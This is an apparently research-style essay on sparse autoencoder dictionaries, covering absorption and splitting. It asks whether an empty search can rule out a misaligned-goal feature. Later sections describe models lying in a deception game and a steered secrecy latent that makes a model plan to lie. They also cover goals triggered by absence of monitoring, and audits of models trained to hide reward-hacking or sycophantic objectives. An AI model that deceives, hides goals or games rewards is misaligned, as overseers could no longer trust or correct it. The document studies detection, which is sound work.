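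A true list of features could exist even if runs disagree about common latents. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 features. Each run recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because a dictionary can use its spare latents in many ways. In another experiment, with fewer latents than features, a group of features that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many latents. A single dictionary can therefore have too many latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones, and separate runs would disagree about both.

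Gerasimov and colleagues have a different explanation, which fits the view that some concepts aren't single directions. They built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Separate runs agreed almost perfectly on the 80. Every run also found the plane, but each represented it with different directions, and a latent there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also occupy much the same region. But that region has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, and a random region that large would capture about 60% of any direction, so some overlap is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues present the plane as only one way that instability can arise.

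The link between frequency and agreement fits both accounts, because a latent that seldom fires gets few corrections during training and so would stay closer to its random starting point whether or not a definitive list exists. The atomic theory predicts more specifically that the boundary between stable and unstable latents should move towards rarer concepts as dictionaries widen. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction falls with width, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the number of shared latents can still rise. To test it properly, researchers would need to train dictionaries from many seeds at several widths, with a suitable k for each width, and follow the same concepts from one width to the next.

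The evidence is thinnest for the rarest latents. The lowest frequency band in the table from Song and colleagues has only 127 latents, all from one small model, and their similarities vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The table doesn't cover latents that fire less than once per ten million tokens.

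## Whether better training removes splitting and absorption

If a better training objective could remove splitting and absorption, they would be weak evidence about the network, because changing the objective changes only the dictionary. One new objective has cut measured absorption about tenfold on a standard test, but it makes another fault worse. No method has yet removed both splitting and absorption completely.

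### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a dictionary with smaller dictionaries inside it, like Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and each smaller dictionary consists of the latents up to a certain position. Training works as follows:

1. Choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. The main experiment used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
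2. Encode the activation once, using all the latents.
3. Rebuild the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
4. Add up the five errors and adjust the latents to reduce the total.

If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

plus a term that revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so there is no sparsity penalty.

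The smallest dictionary has few latents, so it reconstructs best when they are widely applicable. If a specific latent further down the order replaced a general latent on some inputs, the smaller dictionaries would reconstruct those inputs less well, because they don't contain the specific latent.

In the earlier toy data for absorption, the parent's direction p occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the child's direction c on 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the parent latent and the full one also has the child latent.

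| Dictionary | Inner error | Full error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on every case | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Child latent absorbs the parent | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

An ordinary autoencoder counts only the full error, which is zero with or without absorption, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. In the nested version, absorption doubles the total error. Even with a penalty at both levels and λ at 0.2, absorption would reduce the penalty by only about 0.016, much less than the 0.05 it adds to the error.

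Bussmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The five reconstructions also made training take about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that the nesting preserved a general latent for female words. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the name.

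Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in every type of autoencoder they tested as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. Matryoshka dictionaries had the clearest advantage at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above that range, they often weren't the best.

### Tied weights

In the toy case, absorption requires the parent latent's encoder direction, p − c, to differ from its decoder direction, p. Tying the weights forces the two directions to be the same. A parent latent along p then has a dot product of 1 with both p and p + c, so no threshold can make it fire on one but not the other. In toy experiments, ReLU autoencoders with tied weights recovered both parent and child, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then no longer exact.

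Tied weights can fail to prevent absorption in a TopK autoencoder. Suppose only one latent can be active, and the tied child latent points along p + c. On an input of p + c, the child latent's value is 1.41 and the parent latent's is 1, so only the child latent activates. On p alone, the parent latent's value is 1 and the child latent's is 0.71, so only the parent latent activates. Both reconstructions are exact, even though the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of competition usually kept the parent latent inactive in their sparsest TopK dictionaries, so tied weights may not help much there.

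### Feature hedging

Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes hedging, a fault described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When two features are correlated and the dictionary has a latent for only one of them, that latent's direction includes some of the other feature, because this lowers the average reconstruction error.

They trained a single latent on data with the same parent and child frequencies as above. Its encoder and decoder directions both contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one contained a negative component of the other. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help in either case.

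To measure hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over the features mixed into them. They scored hedging as the size of this shift along the new latents' directions, minus its size along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it did not reach zero in any dictionary.

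The inner levels of a Matryoshka dictionary are narrow dictionaries, so they hedge too. In the toy data, the 13-degree lean described earlier lowers the inner error from 0.05 to 0.038. But the lean also causes an error in the full dictionary whenever the parent occurs alone. If both levels are weighted equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the total error is lowest at a lean of about 7 degrees.

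*Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In a toy case with three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. But when the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging with the most common one.

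On Gemma 2 2B, the best results came from giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level, so the innermost of five levels had about a third of the full weight. This version split first-letter features less and detected labelled concepts better than either an ordinary dictionary or a standard Matryoshka one, and it still scored well on absorption.

### When L0 is too low

A dictionary can also mix features when it has enough latents but too few of them can be active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a dictionary with 50 latents on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. The dictionary recovered every feature with an L0 of 11, but when L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features.

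At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary, with its mixed latents, had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there will move away from it. In another experiment, raising L0 to the correct value during training didn't fully repair the latents, but lowering it from too high a value worked.

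Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their accuracy at a given L0. If that L0 is too low, the correct dictionary would score worse than an incorrect one. The slightly lower accuracy of Matryoshka dictionaries is therefore weak evidence against them.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating the correct L0 for a real model by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. Mixed latents share components, so they overlap more. In the toy data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also detected labelled concepts best at an L0 of about 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

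The estimate is rough. In one Gemma layer, overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0. In another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. Zhang and colleagues found that raising L0 also makes first-letter latents less precise.

### Subspaces and distilled latents

Dictionaries whose entries have several dimensions also show less absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compares one for GPT-2, made of 4,096 groups of six directions, with three ordinary dictionaries with the same total number of directions. In the grouped dictionary, absorption kept the main latents from activating in 8.7% of first-letter cases, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best of the other three. The Matryoshka dictionary, which uses nesting, did not beat BatchTopK on this measure in GPT-2, although nesting gave a large gain on Gemma.

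The subspace dictionary preserved slightly less of the model's ability to predict text, scoring 98.7% while the others scored at least 99.6%. Its groups were also harder to describe. Written descriptions scored 83% at predicting when a group would fire, compared with 86–88% for ordinary latents.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep the latents that matter most to the model's output. They train a Matryoshka dictionary and score the latents in its smallest level. A latent's score on each token is its value multiplied by how sensitive the model's prediction error is to a small change along the latent's direction. The smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score becomes the core. For the next cycle, they keep the core's encoder directions fixed and restart everything else from random values. After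 seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been in the core for both of the last two.

New dictionaries built around this core had less absorption than standard Matryoshka ones, though written descriptions of their latents were much less accurate at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents. This exemption could itself reduce absorption by removing the pressure to use fewer latents, which causes absorption, but a version without it showed similar overall trends. Finding the core takes several full training runs, but reusing it takes no extra compute.

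Martin-Linares and Ling's method is unlikely to preserve rare concepts. It summarises each latent's scores by a high percentile over the sampled tokens, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however much it affects the output when it fires.

### How reliable the scores are

Most of these results come from SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests and found serious problems with two. Both remove a few latents and measure whether this affects one concept without disturbing others. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. Matryoshka dictionaries had done especially well on these two tests, so this weakens part of the case for them.

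Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small improvement from one training run may therefore be due to chance. The comparison of weights in *Feature Hedging* is more reliable than most because it used ten seeds for each setting.

The audit left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault. Chanin and colleagues call the score from the test's original version a "rough estimate" of the true rate. The score is precise enough to distinguish 0.49 from 0.05, but perhaps not to rank the better methods.

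Artificial data avoid this problem because researchers know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form trees in which a child can occur only with its parent, and some features are correlated. On average, 34 features are present at a time. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

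Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, had the most accurate reconstructions but matched the true features poorly.

Every feature in this test is a single direction, so a definitive list exists, but dictionaries still fall short of recovering it. Korznikov and colleagues found the same. Part of the shortfall comes from the dictionaries' narrow width, which encourages hedging. *SynthSAEBench* treats the narrow width as part of the problem, because a useful method would have to work without knowing how many features there are.

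### From spelling to abstract concepts

The first-letter test shows whether a method can preserve a common, clearly represented property that has many specific exceptions, but not whether it can do the same for a concept that is rare or hard to label.

The subspace paper extends the test to ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Its own dictionary had an average absorption score, counting partial cases, of 11.3% on first letters and 23.9% on these families. The best ordinary dictionary scored 46.4% on the families. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since the one for families scores each group of six directions as a unit. But the results suggest that absorption isn't limited to spelling, though the families are still sets of particular words rather than abstract concepts.

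Matryoshka dictionaries may also do worse on rare concepts, because their loss discourages a child latent from absorbing its parent only if some nested dictionary contains the parent but not the child. If both latents lie between positions 30,721 and 65,536 in the dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained, only the full reconstruction includes either of them, so absorption is as advantageous as in an ordinary autoencoder. "Starts with S" is common enough to be represented in an early level, but a general concept that seldom appears in the training text might not be. A low absorption rate on first letters therefore wouldn't show whether rarer concepts are absorbed.

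### Whether the hierarchy comes from the researcher

The researcher chooses the number and sizes of the levels in a Matryoshka dictionary but doesn't have to specify relations between concepts, such as that "Lily" is a female name. Training determines which concepts go in each level. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new sizes at random for each batch, which removes the fixed boundaries, but this version scored slightly worse. The other methods also require the researcher to make some choices, such as the number of directions in a group. When the subspace dictionary used groups of two directions instead of six, its absorption on word families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%.

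The nested loss favours a general latent, such as "weekday", over a specific one, such as "Monday", only if the specific features share a component. Suppose a network represented the seven weekdays, all equally common, with perpendicular directions. A single latent along their average would leave the same total error as a single latent for Monday, but its average activation would be higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.14, so a sparsity penalty would favour the "Monday" latent.

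Most of the absorption measured on Gemma 2 2B seems to come from the training objective, since a different objective nearly eliminated it without any change to the network. The dictionary trained with that objective also needed only one latent per letter, so for this concept it nearly removed both splitting and absorption without a hand-made hierarchy. The result is weaker evidence about splitting in general, because an objective that rewards broad latents will keep them wherever specific features share a direction, even if the network never uses that direction on its own.

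## What it takes to show that no misaligned-goal feature exists

Suppose researchers search a dictionary for a misaligned goal, meaning one that the developers did not intend, and find nothing. They might conclude that the network has no feature for such a goal. This absence claim is about the network, but the search covered only the dictionary. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

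1. Coverage: the dictionary has a latent for every feature of the network.
2. Labels: the description of each latent is correct.
3. Recall: each latent fires whenever its feature is present.
4. Form: the goal is a single feature that a person would recognise.
5. Inputs: the tests include some inputs that would activate the goal.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. Researchers can explain one behaviour correctly despite mistakes about unrelated parts, but they can't show that no misaligned-goal feature exists if they have missed or misdescribed any part, because that part could be the feature.

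The problems with dictionaries undermine different premises.

| Problem | Premise | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | Coverage | The goal is too rare to have a latent |
| Non-unique dictionaries | Coverage | Another training run would have found a latent for the goal, but this one didn't |
| Splitting | Form and labels | Several latents each cover one situation where the goal matters, and their labels describe only the situations |
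| Absorption | Recall | The goal's latent stays silent in a situation that has its own latent |

When a feature splits, its information is still in the dictionary. A goal of avoiding shutdown might be spread over latents labelled "server maintenance", "backups" and "staff changes", and a reader would have to notice what they had in common. Absorption is harder to notice, as it was with first letters. The premise about inputs can fail even if the dictionary is perfect.

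The claim that no misaligned-goal feature exists means something different under each of the three views of features. If a network has a finite list of features, the claim is true or false regardless of which dictionary researchers train, and a complete dictionary could settle it. But it is hard to know when a dictionary is complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that no general theorem guarantees that recovered features are a model's unique and complete set.

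If a network has no definitive list of features, the claim "the network has no feature for this goal" is incomplete until someone specifies a dictionary. A search can therefore show only that dictionaries of certain widths have no latent for the goal.

If a network's concepts are not a list of directions, the network might pursue a misaligned goal tacitly, with no feature that represents it. The claim that no misaligned-goal feature exists could then be true and still offer no reassurance.

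### Representing a goal and pursuing it

A network can also have a feature for a goal that it does not pursue. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for treacherous turns, biding one's time, secrecy and manipulation. This did not surprise them, because the model was trained on many stories about people betraying each other. One text that strongly activated the "treacherous turns" latent described companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market. A capable language model therefore almost certainly has some feature for deception. The useful claim is about what such features do, a point already made in the 2022 enumeration plan.

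Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a list of active concepts doesn't determine which proposition a system is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is merely supposing it for the sake of argument. Believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one. Chalmers thinks that sparse autoencoders are better at revealing concepts than propositions, and that published results don't clearly show that their latents encode goals. Some latents might turn out to do so.

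Conversely, Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for sycophantic praise, but sycophancy may be a disposition, in which case the model need not represent it.

Steering experiments give some evidence about what a feature does. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. This shows that the latent can affect behaviour when pushed far outside its normal range, but not that the model uses it that way unprompted. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about latents for hate speech. To show that a model does not use a feature in pursuit of a goal, researchers would need to observe the feature in situations where the goal would matter and check that removing the feature makes no difference.

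Templeton and colleagues give an example of a useful claim: that suppressing or activating certain features provides high assurance that Claude won't give helpful advice on weapons of mass destruction. The claim is about particular features and a particular behaviour. But it still depends on having found all the relevant features, because an undiscovered one could provide another route to the same advice.

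### Whether the labels are right

Nobody can read the texts that activate each of millions of latents, so a search usually relies on short labels, most of them written by a language model. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents. On average, a label narrowed the possibilities to about seven latents.

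A broad label can be accurate but leave out what makes one latent different from the others that share it. Sharing a label isn't a problem in itself, since a search for "deception" will find all ten latents if ten have that label. The researchers had added notes to 70 of the latents, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Some of the "plural nouns" latents fired mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. Someone who ruled out latents by their labels alone would miss these details, and could miss a latent for a goal in the same way if it were labelled "plans and intentions".

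McCann proves that two latents with the same label and the same firing pattern on the test texts must get the same score for how well the label predicts their firing, so a high score can't show that the label identifies only one latent. The 82.1% figure may not carry over to other dictionaries, because it pools latents from two models and many layers, and the most common labels are about grammar, where there are few short descriptions to choose from. McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive but did not test any.

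A latent's label can also accurately describe the texts that activate it but be wrong about the model's behaviour. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), language models played a game in which each was secretly the leader of a faction and other players demanded to know its allegiance. Lying gave it the best chance of winning, and all 38 models lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues examined Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most did not activate during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down and the model kept lying, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas.

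The study covers only 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. One plausible explanation is that the latents detect text *about* deception and need not activate when a model deceives. The labels would then accurately describe what the model represents but wouldn't reliably show what it is doing.

Sometimes the informative latent has a label that nobody would have searched for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a network of its kind cannot do so. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they held this latent at twice its maximum activation, the model replied that it still knew the word. They note that they might not have predicted this latent's involvement.

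### Whether latents fire when they should

Even accurate labels don't help find texts where a latent should fire but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for such failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took 15 texts that activated a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, which they define as the share of the new texts that activated it.

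In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most scored well. But of 1,347 latents whose descriptions predicted their firing with a score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain these failures. When people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples, they rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent.

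Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as Matryoshka dictionaries got wider. Making a dictionary wider to improve its coverage may therefore reduce its recall.

These figures probably overstate how well the dictionaries perform. Tian and colleagues left out every latent with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that didn't fire on shortened versions of its own examples. At a width of a million latents, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample. The test can also miss absorption, because the new texts imitate texts on which the latent already fires. If a latent for words starting with S never fires on "short", that word won't be among the examples and may not be in the imitations either, so the latent could still score close to 1.

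*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 still fire when a text is paraphrased. As k rose from 32 to 128, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 for latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, but hardly changed for those that fire on at least half. The width of the dictionary made little difference. Many of the less common latents only just make it into the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Among the firings closest to the cut-off, 94% disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

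The two studies had different results for the settings. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly with L0, but they mostly studied much wider dictionaries of a different type. If Huang and colleagues are right about TopK dictionaries, raising k reduces absorption but makes the rarer latents less reliable in another way. A new training objective recovered about 9 percentage points of the lost sensitivity. Some of the loss may be correct behavior, since a latent that tracks a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes.

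Neither study covers very rare features. Even the rare group in the GPT-2 study fires at least 5,000 times per million activations. A goal that became active once in a million tokens would be far below the cut-off in both studies.

Features can also interfere with one another. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that, in artificial data, some latents that fired for a feature on its own did not fire when that feature appeared with another. The effect was mild in the most realistic setting, but a goal would always appear alongside many other features.

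Researchers can't yet measure recall for deception or hidden goals, because they have no trustworthy set of examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing so by reflex, without trying to influence what Alice believes. Other models, possibly including the faction leaders in the lying game, may be playing a part because the prompt describes a fictional situation. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. If researchers counted these cases as deception, they would be measuring recall for something other than the strategic deception they are worried about.

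### What an empty search is worth

Two examples with assumed numbers show how much the premises matter. In the first, researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a misaligned goal. Their dictionary has latents for 60% of comparable known concepts, the same share as for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. We also assume, generously, that they always recognise the goal if it has a latent and never raise a false alarm.

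Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the goal. The search would find it in 60 of them and miss it in 40. It would also come up empty for the 900 models without the goal. After an empty search, the chance that the model has the goal is therefore

40 / (40 + 900) ≈ 4.3%

The search has therefore more than halved the probability that the model has a misaligned goal, but the remaining probability is too high to show that no such goal exists. If the label is right only 90% of the time and the latent fires in only 80% of tests, the chance of finding the goal if it exists drops to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a misaligned goal only to 5.9%. To lower it to 0.1%, the search would have to catch about 99.1% of such goals.

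The second illustration concerns repeated tests. Suppose the goal does have a latent, with a recall of 80%, and researchers run five tests in which the goal is active. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. But absorption doesn't strike at random. Testing the S latent on "short" five times would have produced five misses. If the goal arises in a context that always falls in an absorption gap, all five tests miss with certainty.

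A latent with 80% recall might miss a random fifth of cases in every context, or it might work perfectly in four contexts out of five and never in the fifth. If researchers pick one context at random and run all five tests there, the second pattern gives a 20% chance of missing the goal, 625 times the chance under the first pattern, where the tests are independent. Assuming the latent exists and has the right label, five negative tests would reduce the same 10% suspicion to 0.004% under the first pattern but only to 2.2% under the second.

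The remedy is to vary the contexts instead of repeating the same one, though this requires some idea of which contexts matter. Searching dictionaries trained from different seeds may also help, since Suvorikova and colleagues found that the latents of such dictionaries only partly match. But a second dictionary isn't a fully independent check, because absorption comes from which features occur together in the data, and that is the same for both dictionaries.

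### Proving a negative

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard. In Nanda's view, researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but a failed search is little evidence that no such circuit exists, because they may have missed it. It is also unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Nanda had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 expected it to be one useful layer of defence among several, better suited to exposing misalignment than to ruling it out.

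How much an empty result tells us depends on the search. In the first illustration, an empty result lowered the probability from 10% to 4.3%, and a search with better coverage would lower it further. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that negative results are most informative when researchers state their search procedure and measures precisely. Readers can't estimate a probability from "We found no deception feature" alone, but they at least have some basis for an estimate if researchers also report the dictionary's width, the contexts tested and the recall on known concepts.

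One reader of Nanda's argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception circuit in it. They would then not need to prove that no such circuit existed. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model that they cover. Nanda added that a dictionary's reconstruction could carry information that nobody had understood, for instance in the exact values of its latents. The proposal is sound in principle, but with present dictionaries the discarded part would include much of what makes the model useful.

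### Whether "deceptive" is one thing inside the network

All of this assumes that there is something definite to find, which *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions. Calling a system deceptive describes it as an agent with beliefs and aims, while features and circuits describe how it computes its output. Nobody has worked out in general how these two kinds of description are related, and there are several possibilities.

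In the most convenient case, one internal variable matches one state of the agent. Refusal seems to be like this, since some models have a direction that reliably makes them refuse a request. Deception might instead be a combination of simpler states, such as a model of what the user believes, knowledge of the model's own situation and a long-term aim. Each of these has innocent uses, so finding them all would not prove that the model is deceptive, and a search for a single "deception" feature would miss them. A network could also have several overlapping mechanisms for the same thing, so that removing one would leave the others working.

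The hardest possibility is that deception emerges from a process with no simpler description. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although gliders are not part of the rules. Looking for the deception feature might be the same kind of mistake as one the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described, in which a visitor tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised.

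This argument describes a possibility, and its strength depends on how often real networks fit it. Smith and colleagues say deception would be easiest to detect if the model had a "deception" feature that must activate whenever it deceives. They treat the existence of any such shared mechanism as an empirical question. By default, they expect the simpler, reflexive kinds of deception to come from separate mechanisms with little in common. But they don't think detection is hopeless, and strategic deception may need enough planning to leave a more consistent trace.

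### Common goals and rare ones

There is less reason for this pessimism if the goal steers a large part of a model's behaviour, because such a goal has to be active often and dictionaries recover common features first. A goal active on one token in 10,000 would be about 1,200 times as common as a concept with an even chance of having its own latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. If it took the form of a feature, its absence from the dictionary would be surprising, and even an imperfect search that found nothing would be much stronger evidence than the 60% figure suggests.

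However, the reply holds only if the goal is common in the text used to train the dictionary, and that text may differ from the situations where the model acts. The text that Templeton and colleagues used contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. Many latents still worked on such conversations, and even on images, but training might have produced no latent for a goal that is active only when the model acts as an assistant. Researchers could fix this by including the model's own conversations and actions in the dictionary's training data.

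A dictionary can also miss a goal that is too common. If the goal's direction were present at the same strength on every token, the decoder's constant offset would supply it and no latent would be needed. If the training data also included text where the goal is inactive, a separate latent for the goal would improve reconstruction.

The reply is weakest against a goal that becomes active only in response to a rare trigger, such as convincing evidence that nobody is monitoring the model. Suppose the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about 80 times as many live latents as that model's largest dictionary to have an even chance of containing the goal. Test inputs are just as much of a problem, because ten million tokens of ordinary text would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger. Even if researchers were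 certain to recognise the goal once it became active, finding nothing in that text would lower an initial 10% probability that the goal exists only to 9.9%.

Chalmers's account of beliefs and desires explains why a dormant goal is hard to find with a dictionary of activations. People still have beliefs and desires while they are asleep. A network's equivalent of these inactive attitudes would be stored in its weights, but the dictionary can reveal only what is active on a given input.

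Some evidence might be available before the trigger appears. A model waiting for an opportunity has to check whether it has arrived, and it could check often even if the opportunity is rare. But a feature for "nobody is monitoring this" would also be useful for understanding a spy novel or a question about office security. A dictionary might also have a latent for the goal's subject, learned from texts that discuss it. Templeton and colleagues found that their latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of such flaws and on code that contained them, and they hoped that other safety-relevant latents would generalise in the same way. If they did, dictionaries would cover rare goals better. But to tell whether the model was pursuing the goal or only reading about it, researchers would still need to see what the latent does when the model has its opportunity, so they would have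 to guess the trigger or imitate it convincingly.

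## What searches for hidden goals have found and missed

A search that finds nothing is easier to interpret if we know how often similar searches succeed when there is something to find. Researchers can measure this by training a goal or habit into a model, then asking people or AI agents who haven't been told what it is to look for it.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades the model instead of doing what its developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

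Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, describes the result as a win for the teams that could use interpretability. But Nanda thinks the comparison was a bit unfair, because researchers had spent a year getting good at sparse autoencoders and nobody had put similar effort into debugging models from the outside. Nanda adds that people have since worked out how to do the same thing as the winning teams without using a dictionary.

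One model and four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) got around this by having AI agents play the same game many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

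Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. One agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with a separate check. The 42% win rate may be too high for new cases, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game. Outside auditors may also lack the access needed to search the training data.

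A newer method may reduce the need for access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could read these descriptions beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data.

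This method has no list of latents, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a width. But the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and a description can omit something that contributes little to the activation. If no description mentions a goal, researchers can claim only that the goal was not prominent enough in the activations they examined to be described.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

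AuditBench applies the same idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used milder or stronger training to stop the model from confessing, which gives four versions of the model for each behaviour.

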